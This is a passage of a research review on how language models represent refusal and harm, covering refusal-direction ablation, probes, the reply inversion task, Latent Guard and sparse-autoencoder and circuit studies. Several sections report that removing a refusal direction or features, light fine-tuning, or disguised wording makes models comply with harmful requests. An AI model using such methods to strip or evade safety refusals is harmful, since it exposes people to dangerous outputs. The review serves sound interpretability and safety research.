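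Son and colleagues trained one probe to separate safety refusals from their controls, then applied it to refusals from ignorance, where it was right 80–86% of the time. A probe trained on refusals from ignorance scored about 95% on that kind of refusal but only 58–63% on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This difference in transfer suggests that the two kinds of refusal don't have identical representations.

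This may be because the probe for ignorance relied on signs that a name or document was fictional, which don't help with a request about a real person. Son and colleagues propose that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for it later, as features for uncertainty or safety policy become prominent in the upper layers. This fits the mix of shared and specialised features that Joad and colleagues describe. However, the 213 sets include only cases where all six models refused and answered as intended, so they leave out borderline requests, where the two grounds for refusal might interact.

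### A working control with unclear content

The phrase "single direction" fairly describes a working method for controlling refusal, but it is too strong as a description of what the models learned. The method worked on new prompts in 13 models. Maskey and colleagues reproduced much of the effect in a later Llama model, where removing the direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%. They also cite work in which the direction carries over between languages.

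Arditi and colleagues ranked candidate directions by how strongly they affected refusal. To save time, they estimated refusal from the probability that the reply would begin with a typical refusal token. This procedure selects a direction that is good at controlling how a reply begins. It does not test whether that direction represents harm, and it cannot rule out that other directions would also work. Arditi and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof and leave open whether the direction represents refusal, "harm", "danger" or something with no simple name.

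More importantly, nearly any account of what safety training teaches would predict such a control. A model has to decide whether to refuse before it writes the first word of its reply, whether it understands harm, reacts to the word "kill", or refuses because the prompt looks like a test. At the post-instruction tokens, just before the reply begins, all three kinds of model could have a single direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and controls whether the model refuses. The 2024 experiment would give the same result for each of them.

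The evidence about what models learn to refuse comes from what activates the refusal control. Later studies rule out the simplest account, in which the same signal triggers every refusal. Removing a safety direction only partly eliminates refusals of impossible requests, wrongly refused prompts are represented differently across tasks, and refusals from ignorance share only part of their representation with refusals for safety. Researchers have also reported a separate direction for harmfulness, but these findings don't establish that the safety part responds to harm itself rather than to the wording of harmful prompts.

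## Whether models represent harm, refusal or suspicious wording

To find out whether refusal responds to harm or only to the wording of harmful requests, researchers first have to separate what a model has registered about a request from how it is about to respond. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to do this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama-2-chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B. They make a good case that these models have different representations of harm and refusal, but their experiments only partly address whether the harm representation goes beyond wording.

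### Two positions in the prompt

Researchers usually compute refusal directions at the last post-instruction token, just before the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues also took activations at the last token of the request. The model has processed the whole request by either token, but it normally starts a reply only after the later one. The activations may therefore carry more information about the request at the earlier token and more about whether to refuse at the later one.

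To see how much refusal depends on the template, they removed the post-instruction tokens from prompts containing requests from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions.

| Model | Refusal rate with post-instruction tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Refusal evidently depends partly on these tokens, most of all in Llama 3. But all three models still refused most of the requests, so refusal cannot form only in the template. Some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar format rather than from a missing step in the computation, because the models learned to reply after a complete template.

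### Requests where harm and refusal come apart

A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so any difference between the two groups could reflect harm, refusal or both. Harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses can help separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues found many of the accepted harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and took the refused harmless ones from XSTest. Llama 3, for example, refused to discuss the easiest way to sever one's employment with a company.

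They compared these mistakes with the model's correct decisions. For each layer and each of the two positions, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centre, and those of accepted harmless requests to get another. The score of a new activation h is a difference of two cosines:

s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

An activation with cosines of 0.75 and 0.60 has a score of 0.15, which is positive, so the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. If activations at a position mainly reflect harm, accepted harmful requests should have positive scores and refused harmless requests negative ones. If they mainly reflect refusal, the signs should be reversed.

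| Group | Sign if activations reflect harm | Sign if activations reflect refusal | Average at last instruction token | Average at last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Positive | Negative | Mostly positive | Negative once the refusal signal appears |
| Harmless but refused | Negative | Positive | Mostly negative | Positive once the refusal signal appears |

The refusal pattern at the later token appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the two tokens before the end of the request and every template token after it. Only the last instruction token sorted both groups by harm in all three models.

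The choice of datasets weakens the result at the earlier token. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, while the accepted harmless requests included Alpaca instructions and other XSTest prompts. A refused XSTest prompt could therefore be close to the harmless centre because it is written like other XSTest prompts. The later token does not have the same problem, because there the refused XSTest prompts moved towards the refused harmful requests despite the difference in style. This makes the evidence that the later token reflects refusal stronger than the evidence that the earlier one reflects harm.

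### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference between mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. They compute the refusal direction the same way from refused and accepted requests, but at the last post-instruction token. In Llama 2, the two directions have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) reports that they are also separate in newer models, furthest apart in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and with a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B.

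However, both directions can cause refusal. At the best layer for each, steering Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse 94% of harmless requests, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Refusal rates can't show whether the two directions work differently, because steering could cause refusal either by making the model treat a request as harmful or by triggering refusal directly.

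The reply inversion task makes the two effects point in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the pattern in ordinary chat, where recognising harm leads to a negative reply and finding none leads to an agreeable one.

| Request | Answer before steering | Steering | Result in Qwen2 |
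|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Towards harm | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Towards refusal | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Away from harm | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Away from refusal | Generally stays "Certainly" |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", which is the right answer if the model now represents the request as harmful. If the direction only triggered refusal, the answer should have stayed "No". Adding the refusal direction did not have this effect. Steering away from refusal on harmless requests even tended to produce "Certainly", although the requests were no more harmful than before. This suggests that the refusal direction controls something like a readiness to answer negatively.

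The result also suggests that Gemma's claim about the dangers of yoga in the 2024 refusal experiment followed from its refusal rather than causing it, although the inversion task used different models.

Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but they applied the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect on Qwen2 when they restricted it to the request. That result shows that the two directions affect the answer differently even when applied to the same tokens. However, the opposite answers in the main experiment may partly come from steering different tokens.

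The researchers also had to adapt the wording of the question to each model, because small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request. They compared the two directions with each other but didn't test random directions of the same length, which would have shown how easily any large disturbance changes a one-word answer.

Even with those controls, the task would separate harm from refusal but not from alarming language. If the harmfulness direction actually represented alarming language, adding it to a harmless request could still make the model answer that the request might cause harm, as a direction for harm would.

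### Kinds of harm and further training

Zhao and colleagues also computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. The refusal direction for the same category was more similar to the other refusal directions, with an average of 0.89.

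The differences affected behaviour in the inversion task. For harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, steering away from that category's own direction changed the answer to "No" every time. The direction for political campaigning produced "No" for only 32% of the requests, and the average direction across all categories did so for 52%. The direction for adult content worked as well as the category's own, however, so the boundaries between the model's categories do not simply follow the dataset's labels. Zhao and colleagues interpret these results as a fine-grained representation of risk. But different topics use different words, so a model that represented only suspicious wording would probably also have different directions for them.

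A small amount of further training can make these models accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that when this happened, the harm scores of new harmful requests hardly changed. Accepting a request is therefore weak evidence that a model no longer represents it as harmful. The scores could still reflect suspicious wording rather than harm, since the wording of the requests also stayed the same.

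Another result from the same experiment complicates the division between the two positions. At the last post-instruction token, the retrained models still had different activations for harmless requests and the harmful ones they now accepted. Steering harmless requests along this difference produced refusals. The models accepted both groups, so the difference cannot simply record the final decision. The later token must also carry either some information about harm or a weakened refusal signal that no longer determines the reply. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and allow that models may mix the two representations in other ways.

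### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a classifier called Latent Guard. It averages the score at the last instruction token across all layers and labels the request harmful if the average is positive. The centres come from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and the classifier uses activations that the model already computes. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model trained to label inputs as safe or unsafe.

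| Model and classifier | Harmless requests the model refused | Harmful requests the model accepted | Harmful requests reworded persuasively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Llama Guard 3 | 84.4% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2, Latent Guard | 100.0% | 93.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3, Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 37.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3, Latent Guard | 78.5% | 59.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2, Llama Guard 3 | 50.0% | 59.4% | 17.8% |
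| Qwen2, Latent Guard | 91.6% | 54.6% | 75.0% |

The figures are shares of requests classified correctly. Llama Guard 3's scores vary between models because the test requests depend on which mistakes each model made. Across all 15 comparisons, which include two other kinds of disguised harmful request, Latent Guard did better in 11 and worse in three.

These tests favour Latent Guard because the harmless requests come from XSTest, which also contributed to the pool of harmless examples. Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar data. It caught 34.0% of the unsafe prompts in the ToxicChat dataset when based on Qwen2 and 31.7% when based on Llama 3, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version of Latent Guard caught 72.7%, but it labelled only 35.3% of the safe prompts correctly.

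The result was similar on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the Qwen2 version recognised between 20% and 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. When Zhao and colleagues added a few harmful examples from the relevant category, such as 50 sexual texts, the range rose to 83–95%. They attribute the earlier failures to a narrow set of examples, which makes sense if harm has a different direction in each category. But a classifier that relied on the vocabulary and format of its examples would also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text and improve once examples of them were added.

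### Reading harm in an untrained network

The strongest reason to suspect wording comes from a network that had learned nothing. Maruyama and Pace, in an exploratory report written for the LessWrong forum, followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of training to the finished Instruct model. (The forum's automatic screening rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models. The authors released their code and directions, so others can check the measurements.)

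They computed directions from seven categories of harmful prompts in the BeaverTails dataset, with Alpaca as the harmless contrast, and evaluated them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

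The directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even near initialisation, when the weights are still almost random and the network can't represent harm. Even then, the network turns different tokens into different activations, so a direction can separate two datasets that use different words. A high AUROC on such datasets is therefore very weak evidence of what training taught the model.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary with the same meaning. AUROC at early checkpoints fell to about 0.6–0.8, but it improved unevenly during training and was high again after post-training. The improvement from early to late checkpoints is better evidence of learning than the final score alone, because every checkpoint was tested on the same wording. However, the rewriting may have replaced some of the old difference in vocabulary between harmful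 and harmless prompts with a new difference in style, because the instructions asked for uncommon synonyms and for academic language or slang in the harmful prompts, and for formal or technical language in the harmless ones.

Part of the geometry of harm categories was also present at the first checkpoint. There, as in the finished model, drug offences, financial crime, other non-violent crime and violence formed a fairly tight group, with privacy further away. Finding different directions for different categories therefore does not prove that a model has learned to distinguish kinds of risk.

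Steering distinguished early directions from later ones more clearly. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either made the finished model incoherent or, when scaled down, failed to control refusal. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards had modest effects in the expected direction, and those from after post-training had much stronger effects. The same procedure therefore found a readable difference at every stage, but the finished model used only the differences found later in training. Adding the harm direction raised refusal sharply, while subtracting it lowered refusal only a little, so something else must also support refusal.

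### Rewriting harmful prompts as harmless ones

*False Sense of Security* (2025) makes the most direct case against probes, and Maruyama and Pace built several of their tests on it. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the training datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. A Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on BeaverTails prompts recognised 41.7% of AdvBench's harmful requests, and one trained on another dataset recognised 15.2%.

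Wang and colleagues then compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short word sequences occur in a prompt. Most of the classifiers scored above 95% on the familiar datasets. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done very little processing, scored 94–98%. A good score on such data is therefore no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond the text itself.

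Their most informative control removed the harm from harmful prompts but kept the phrasing, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should label the new prompts harmless. The table shows the results for prompts based on AdvBench, including a version that GPT-4o also paraphrased.

| Model | Harmful originals labelled harmful | Harmless rewrites labelled harmless | Paraphrased rewrites labelled harmless |
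|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified roughly three-quarters of the harmless rewrites as harmful, but most of those errors disappeared when the phrasing changed. The probes were therefore responding largely to how AdvBench requests are phrased, even with the dangerous nouns removed. Vocabulary also affected the probes, since they wrongly flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

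These results are better evidence about the probes than about the models. The training data contrasted harmful requests with ordinary instructions and had few harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, so a probe could fit the data without using any representation of harm the model might have. Some of the rewrites were also strange. GPT-4o was instructed to substitute harmless words that sound or look like the originals, with "lauder clothes" given as a replacement for "launder money". A model may not represent a sentence like that as an ordinary harmless request.

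Wang and colleagues agree that the probes may be at fault. When they asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, accuracy was 96.5–100%, and they conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they report this test only on the original datasets, where word counts also work very well. Asking about the bread prompts would have tested understanding better.

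### When the user states a harmful purpose

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied "harm pressure" through behaviour other than refusal in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 factual questions with two possible answers. It answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement that the user intended harm preceded each question. The base model still answered every question correctly with these statements included, so later training must have created this effect or made it active.

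The score of 48.1% after the drop is about what guessing would give, whereas a model that recognised the right answer and always avoided it would score near zero. The internal measurements also fit guessing better than deliberate withholding. A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, so the information was present, but the attention heads that normally carry the right answer forward no longer attended to it reliably.

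Goel and colleagues traced this to an interaction between two kinds of feature. Harm-detection features were active on the user's harmful phrases, while a separate "refuse-and-redirect" feature was active when the model was about to offer a safer alternative. Together they reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%, but suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not do so consistently. Goel and colleagues therefore found a distinction between harm and refusal in a much larger model than those Zhao and colleagues studied, using a different method. Anthropic asks readers to treat notes like this one as preliminary.

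The experiment usefully varies the user's stated purpose while keeping the question the same. But stating a harmful purpose also adds harmful phrases, and the harm-detection features respond to those phrases. Separating the effect of purpose from that of wording would require also asking each question with an introduction that uses the same words for a harmless purpose, such as preventing the harm.

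Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested more directly what the refusal decision depends on. Using 42 pairs of matched requests in Olmo 3 7B, he copied part of the activation from one request into the other and measured how much of the refusal response transferred. The copied part came from a small subspace he had computed by comparing moral with neutral text. As he copied more of this subspace, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction achieved.

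In this model, refusal seems to depend on something narrower than moral judgement. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal also lay outside the moral subspace, so other cues, including wording, could play a part. The result may not generalise, since refusal in Llama 3.1 8B responded to a broader range of moral content.

### Controls for vocabulary

To test whether a probe relies on vocabulary, researchers need harmless and harmful prompts that share the same alarming words, as in XSTest, and a text-only classifier for comparison. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used both controls on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups, each containing harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts, such as questions about killing a Python process and about killing a person. Tsatsos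 then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so it could not rely on contrasts it had already seen.

The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15–0.20 AUROC. On an independent set built mainly from OR-Bench, another collection of prompts that sound harmful but are not, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes also flagged 29–42% of these harmless prompts. These results are the clearest published evidence that activations contain information about harm beyond simple word statistics, but the false positives show that the probes still respond to the appearance of harm. The models were base models, so safety training did not create whatever the probes detected.

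David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, drew on 13 benchmarks and tested probes on attack datasets left out of training. A direction learned from other sources identified harmful prompts from a new source with an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.96 in Qwen 3.5 9B. Better training data may explain some of the difference between these results and the collapse that Wang and colleagues found.

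The results also depend on the measure used. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues counted correct labels at a fixed threshold. If a probe scored every harmful prompt above every harmless rewrite, but scored all of them above the threshold, it would label them all harmful. Its AUROC would be perfect, but its accuracy on the rewrites would be zero. This may be why Maruyama and Pace found that AUROC on the same rewritten prompts started near chance in the untrained network and rose with training, although Wang and colleagues' probes mislabelled most of those prompts.

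Before reading the activations, David and Fomin also tried adding an instruction to classify the input, which improved detection by up to about 4 points on a 100-point AUROC scale. In Llama and Gemma, however, an instruction to sort inputs into meaningless classes A and B worked about as well as one that named the classes malicious and benign, so the improvement evidently did not come from reminding the model of the concept. They do not claim that their probes detect actual harmfulness.

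The table lists the controls that bear on vocabulary and phrasing.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| The same test on an untrained network | Token identities are enough | Maruyama and Pace: they are enough on standard data, but much less so on rewritten prompts |
| A classifier that sees only the text | Word statistics are enough | Wang and colleagues: nearly enough on standard data. Tsatsos: not enough on XSTest, though the gap can be small elsewhere |
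| Harmless prompts with alarming words | The probe reacts to vocabulary | Tsatsos: 29–42% false alarms. Wang and colleagues: 40–80% |
| Harmful prompts in unfamiliar words | The probe needs known harmful terms | Maruyama and Pace: high scores only after substantial training |
| Harmless content in the phrasing of harmful prompts | The probe reacts to phrasing | Wang and colleagues: about three-quarters mislabelled |

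*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) compared probes on easily distinguished harmless prompts with probes on harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, the probes performed best at early to middle layers on the easy prompts and at substantially later layers on the difficult ones. This is consistent with a model that first registers the words and then computes something from the meaning of the whole request, though any judgement that depends on context might also take more layers.

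The probe results in the table show only what can be read from a model's activations. The main causal tests, including the reply inversion task and the steering experiments in Olmo 3, used directions computed from prompts that differ in wording as well as harm. A better test would compute the harmfulness direction from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts matched for vocabulary and phrasing, then repeat the inversion task on harmful requests in mild language, with random directions for comparison. If only the matched direction changed the model's answers about harm, vocabulary would be a much less plausible explanation.

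## Sparse features and the circuits traced through them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could in principle separate concepts that a difference of means mixes together, giving weapons, apologetic phrasing and the decision to refuse their own features. Researchers could then test which features refusal depends on. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that SAEs can extract interpretable features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Most later work on refusal uses much smaller open models, for which other groups have already published SAEs.

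### How researchers find safety features

In a typical search, researchers run a model on prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, and record how strongly each feature activates. They rank the features by how much their activation differs between the two groups, then read the text that most strongly activates the top-ranked ones. Finally, they strengthen or weaken those features to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

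Joad and colleagues ranked features by frequency to find their shared core of refusal features. They left out harmful prompts the model accepted and harmless prompts it refused, because the model already behaves abnormally on those. But harm and refusal always occur together in the remaining prompts, so the ranking can't distinguish a harm feature from a refusal feature.

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) ranked the features of Gemma 2 2B by activation strength and found that each of the top 50 was active on only one to three refused prompts, too few to establish any connection with refusal. Ranking by frequency favoured features that respond to almost anything. One was active on 69% of refused prompts and 41% of harmless ones, at nearly the same strength. Yet later tests showed that removing this feature weakened refusal more than removing any of the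 other 49 final candidates, which suggests that a feature's statistics are a poor guide to its causal importance.

The comparison also determines what kind of feature researchers find. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at the words of a refusal instead of the request, and chose features that were often and strongly active on them. Steering with these features made Qwen3 models refuse, but they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". A feature that only made the model write "I'm sorry" could therefore pass both the selection and the steering test.

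*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports something close to this in one small model. Its SAE describes each activation with 50 of 32,768 features. The features that make up the refusal direction mostly relate to tone, such as hedging, official politeness, the first person and apology. Only one produces the opening word of the refusal, and the direction's causal effect comes from that word. The study compared refusals with wrong answers, so features for harm were unlikely to appear.

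To intervene on a feature, researchers change its strength and leave the rest of the activation alone. If feature j has strength zⱼ and direction dⱼ, then giving it a new strength zⱼ′ changes the activation x to

x′ = x + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ) dⱼ

Setting the new strength to zero removes the feature, and holding the strength at any fixed value is called clamping. The formula keeps the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction error alone can't explain a change in behaviour.

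### Separate features for harm and refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used interventions to separate harm from refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction and estimated how much each one affected the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help". They kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effects across all layers. When they searched all features instead of only those near the refusal direction, irrelevant features ranked highly for Gemma, such as ones for creativity and programming syntax.

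Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harm, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on the list for every category. They call these refusal features and the remaining ones harm features. Suppressing the refusal features weakened refusal more than suppressing the harm features did, even within the harm features' own category.

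They then suppressed only the harm features and measured the effect on the refusal features. As a control, they suppressed random feature sets 100 times larger.

| Model | Suppressed features | Drop in refusal-feature activity | Drop in the probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 19% | 0.04 |

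This is good evidence that the harm features drive the refusal features, which are most active at the post-instruction tokens, just before the reply. But in Llama, suppressing the harm features alone rarely stopped the model from refusing, apparently because its refusal features were still about half as active as usual.

The experiment doesn't fully justify the names "harm feature" and "refusal feature". A feature for danger in general would count as a refusal feature under this definition, because it would respond to all seven categories. Some of the harm features were also fairly general, with labels such as violence, legal terminology and consequences. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model might move from harm to legality, then to consequences and finally to refusal, but they didn't test this sequence.

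They also compared plainly harmful requests with versions disguised as harmless. When a disguise succeeded, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than on the plain version. The harm features were 49% less active in Gemma but only 10% less active in Llama. The Llama result resembles Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can accept a request and still represent it as harmful.

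Yeo and colleagues offer two explanations for the larger drop in Gemma. The harm features may partly respond to wording, since SAE features often depend on particular tokens and the disguises replace harmful verbs. But most of the drop occurred at the template tokens, which are identical in both versions, so these features may also contribute to the refusal decision.

### Features that stay silent until others are removed

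Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for a larger set of features that refusal depends on in the same two models. For each harmful prompt, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction and added more until removing them all ended the refusal. They then tested the features in small random blocks and kept a block only if removing it clearly changed the probability of "I". They repeated this with three random seeds and kept only the features that survived every time, which left 110 distinct features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

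The third stage looked for features that interact with those already found. It uses a factorisation machine, a model that predicts an outcome from individual features and from pairs of them:

ŷ = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ᵢ₎ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the strength of feature i, wᵢ is its effect on its own, and vᵢ is a short vector that determines how it combines with other features. A linear probe has no pair terms, so it can't represent a feature that matters only when another is active. Prakash and colleagues trained the machine on feature activations from harmful and ordinary prompts, then added features whose vectors resembled those of the second-stage features.

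Removing the features from the second stage ended refusal on 33% of 861 harmful prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Removing equal numbers of random active features did so on only five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama. In Llama, the features added in the third stage were also effective by themselves. Features chosen by a linear probe did much worse, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on non-linear interactions. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the factorisation machine's ranking started from features already known to matter.

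Prakash and colleagues' most surprising finding was that many of the critical features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts in question. Removing an inactive feature should change nothing, but when they removed only the active features, refusal ended on fewer prompts. The number fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They attribute this to redundancy, where some features stay inactive while earlier ones are active, and become active if the earlier ones are removed. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

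To check this, they removed the active features and recorded what the silent ones did. In Llama, 74% of the silent features became active at template tokens, and about 97% of those did so at the marker that opens the text. A transformer's first token can't receive information from later ones, so its activations are the same for harmful and harmless requests. Features that become active there can't be detecting harm in the request, as a backup system would need to, although they may still affect refusal because every later token can attend to the first. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their own study because its activations are abnormally large.

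The evidence for redundancy is stronger in Gemma, where the features became active on many different tokens and the opening marker accounted for only 16% of the activity. When Prakash and colleagues amplified these features on harmless questions, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, then refused to discuss it as the amplification increased. The same test mostly made Llama incoherent.

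### Tracing a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attribution graphs show in more detail how features influence one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's refusals usually begin with "I", so they built the graphs backwards from that word.

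When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those combine with features for a conversation between a human and an assistant to activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which raises the probability that the model outputs "I".

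Another of their examples has no alarming words. Claude refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, but it will advertise either product alone. A list of suspicious words could produce this pattern only if it included combinations of words. That is possible, since warnings about bleach and ammonia are common and a model could associate the pair with danger without knowing the chemistry.

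Lindsey and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. They estimated how strongly each feature generally influences every other one, then traced the connections into and out of a general feature for harmful requests. The features that drive it respond to particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, and are active mostly in ordinary text. The general feature is active mainly when a user makes a harmful request to an assistant, and it influences refusal features deeper in the model.

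This adds an intermediate step to the account from Yeo and colleagues, whose features common to all categories could include both general harm and refusal. Lindsey and colleagues checked the pattern with graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and found several dozen features that repeatedly influenced refusals and were strongly connected to one another. The features formed loose groups by meaning, which suggests that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

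The general feature is the best candidate so far for a concept of harm that controls refusal. It collects input about many different dangers, which fits such a concept but would also largely fit a feature that responds to whatever resembles the harmful requests in the safety data. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about separate harms from ordinary text and that later training connects them. Part of their evidence is that dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features.

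The route to refusal can also differ between similar prompts. In a follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers examined a version of the bomb request that the model still refuses even though the word "bomb" is concealed. They found no features specifically for making a bomb. The features for the word "bomb" connected directly to the features for harmful requests.

### What the graphs leave out

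Lindsey and colleagues build these graphs using a replacement model, which substitutes 30 million features for the MLPs. On each prompt, they add error nodes to supply whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. These nodes keep the calculation accurate but have no interpretation.

Because the graph holds attention weights fixed, it also omits part of how refusal works. Given another request that disguised its subject, Claude began to answer and refused only when it reached a new sentence. The graph showed features for new sentences contributing to the refusal, but further tests indicated that these features acted mainly by changing where the model attended, which the graph can't show.

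The graphs also include only active features, so they can't show why a feature, such as one for refusal, stayed inactive. The researchers describe their pruned and grouped diagrams as subjective simplifications.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. The researchers fixed their labels and groups first, then tested the diagrams by intervening on the original model. A successful intervention confirms the part of the diagram it tests, but it can't reveal a parallel path that the replacement model missed.

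### Features that other features suppress

Swain and Dutta address the problem of silent features. About 99% of features are inactive on any given prompt, most of them because they are irrelevant to it. But a feature can also be silent because other features counteract the input. Suppose a request contributes 5 to a safety feature that needs at least 2 to activate, and a feature for fiction contributes −4. The total is 1, so the safety feature stays silent and looks like an irrelevant one.

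Their score, counterfactual activation potential (CAP), is meant to identify such features. For each feature f, they calculate

α = e · r

γ = Σₛ |wₛ| aₛ

CAP = z(α) × z(γ) × SC

In the first line, e is the direction that feature f responds to and r is the residual stream, so α measures how strongly the activation matches the feature. The second line sums the influence of every active feature s that suppresses f, where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛ is the weight of its negative connection to f. The function z converts each value to standard deviations above or below the average for the model's tested features. SC, or safety criticality, is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers remove feature f.

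They applied the score to five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen3 8B, they started with 35,831 features that were active at least once. They kept 50 that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones, by a measure combining frequency, strength and consistency. They removed each of the 50 in turn while the model answered up to 100 prompts it had previously refused. A language model judged the replies.

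Across the five models, 78% to 100% of the candidates passed this test. A candidate passed if removing it reversed at least one refusal. That is a lenient threshold, but many candidates had much larger effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing any one of the 47 that passed reversed at least 20% of the refusals tested. A separate search in three of the models, using another collection of harmful prompts called HarmBench, found largely the same features.

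The score is harder to interpret. The residual stream already contains whatever the suppressing features wrote to it, so α doesn't measure what the input would have contributed without them. The z values also give a positive score to features that are below average on both α and γ. Six of the ten highest-scoring features are of this kind in each of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B. Swain and Dutta's own results therefore contradict their claim that a high score requires both strong input and strong suppression.

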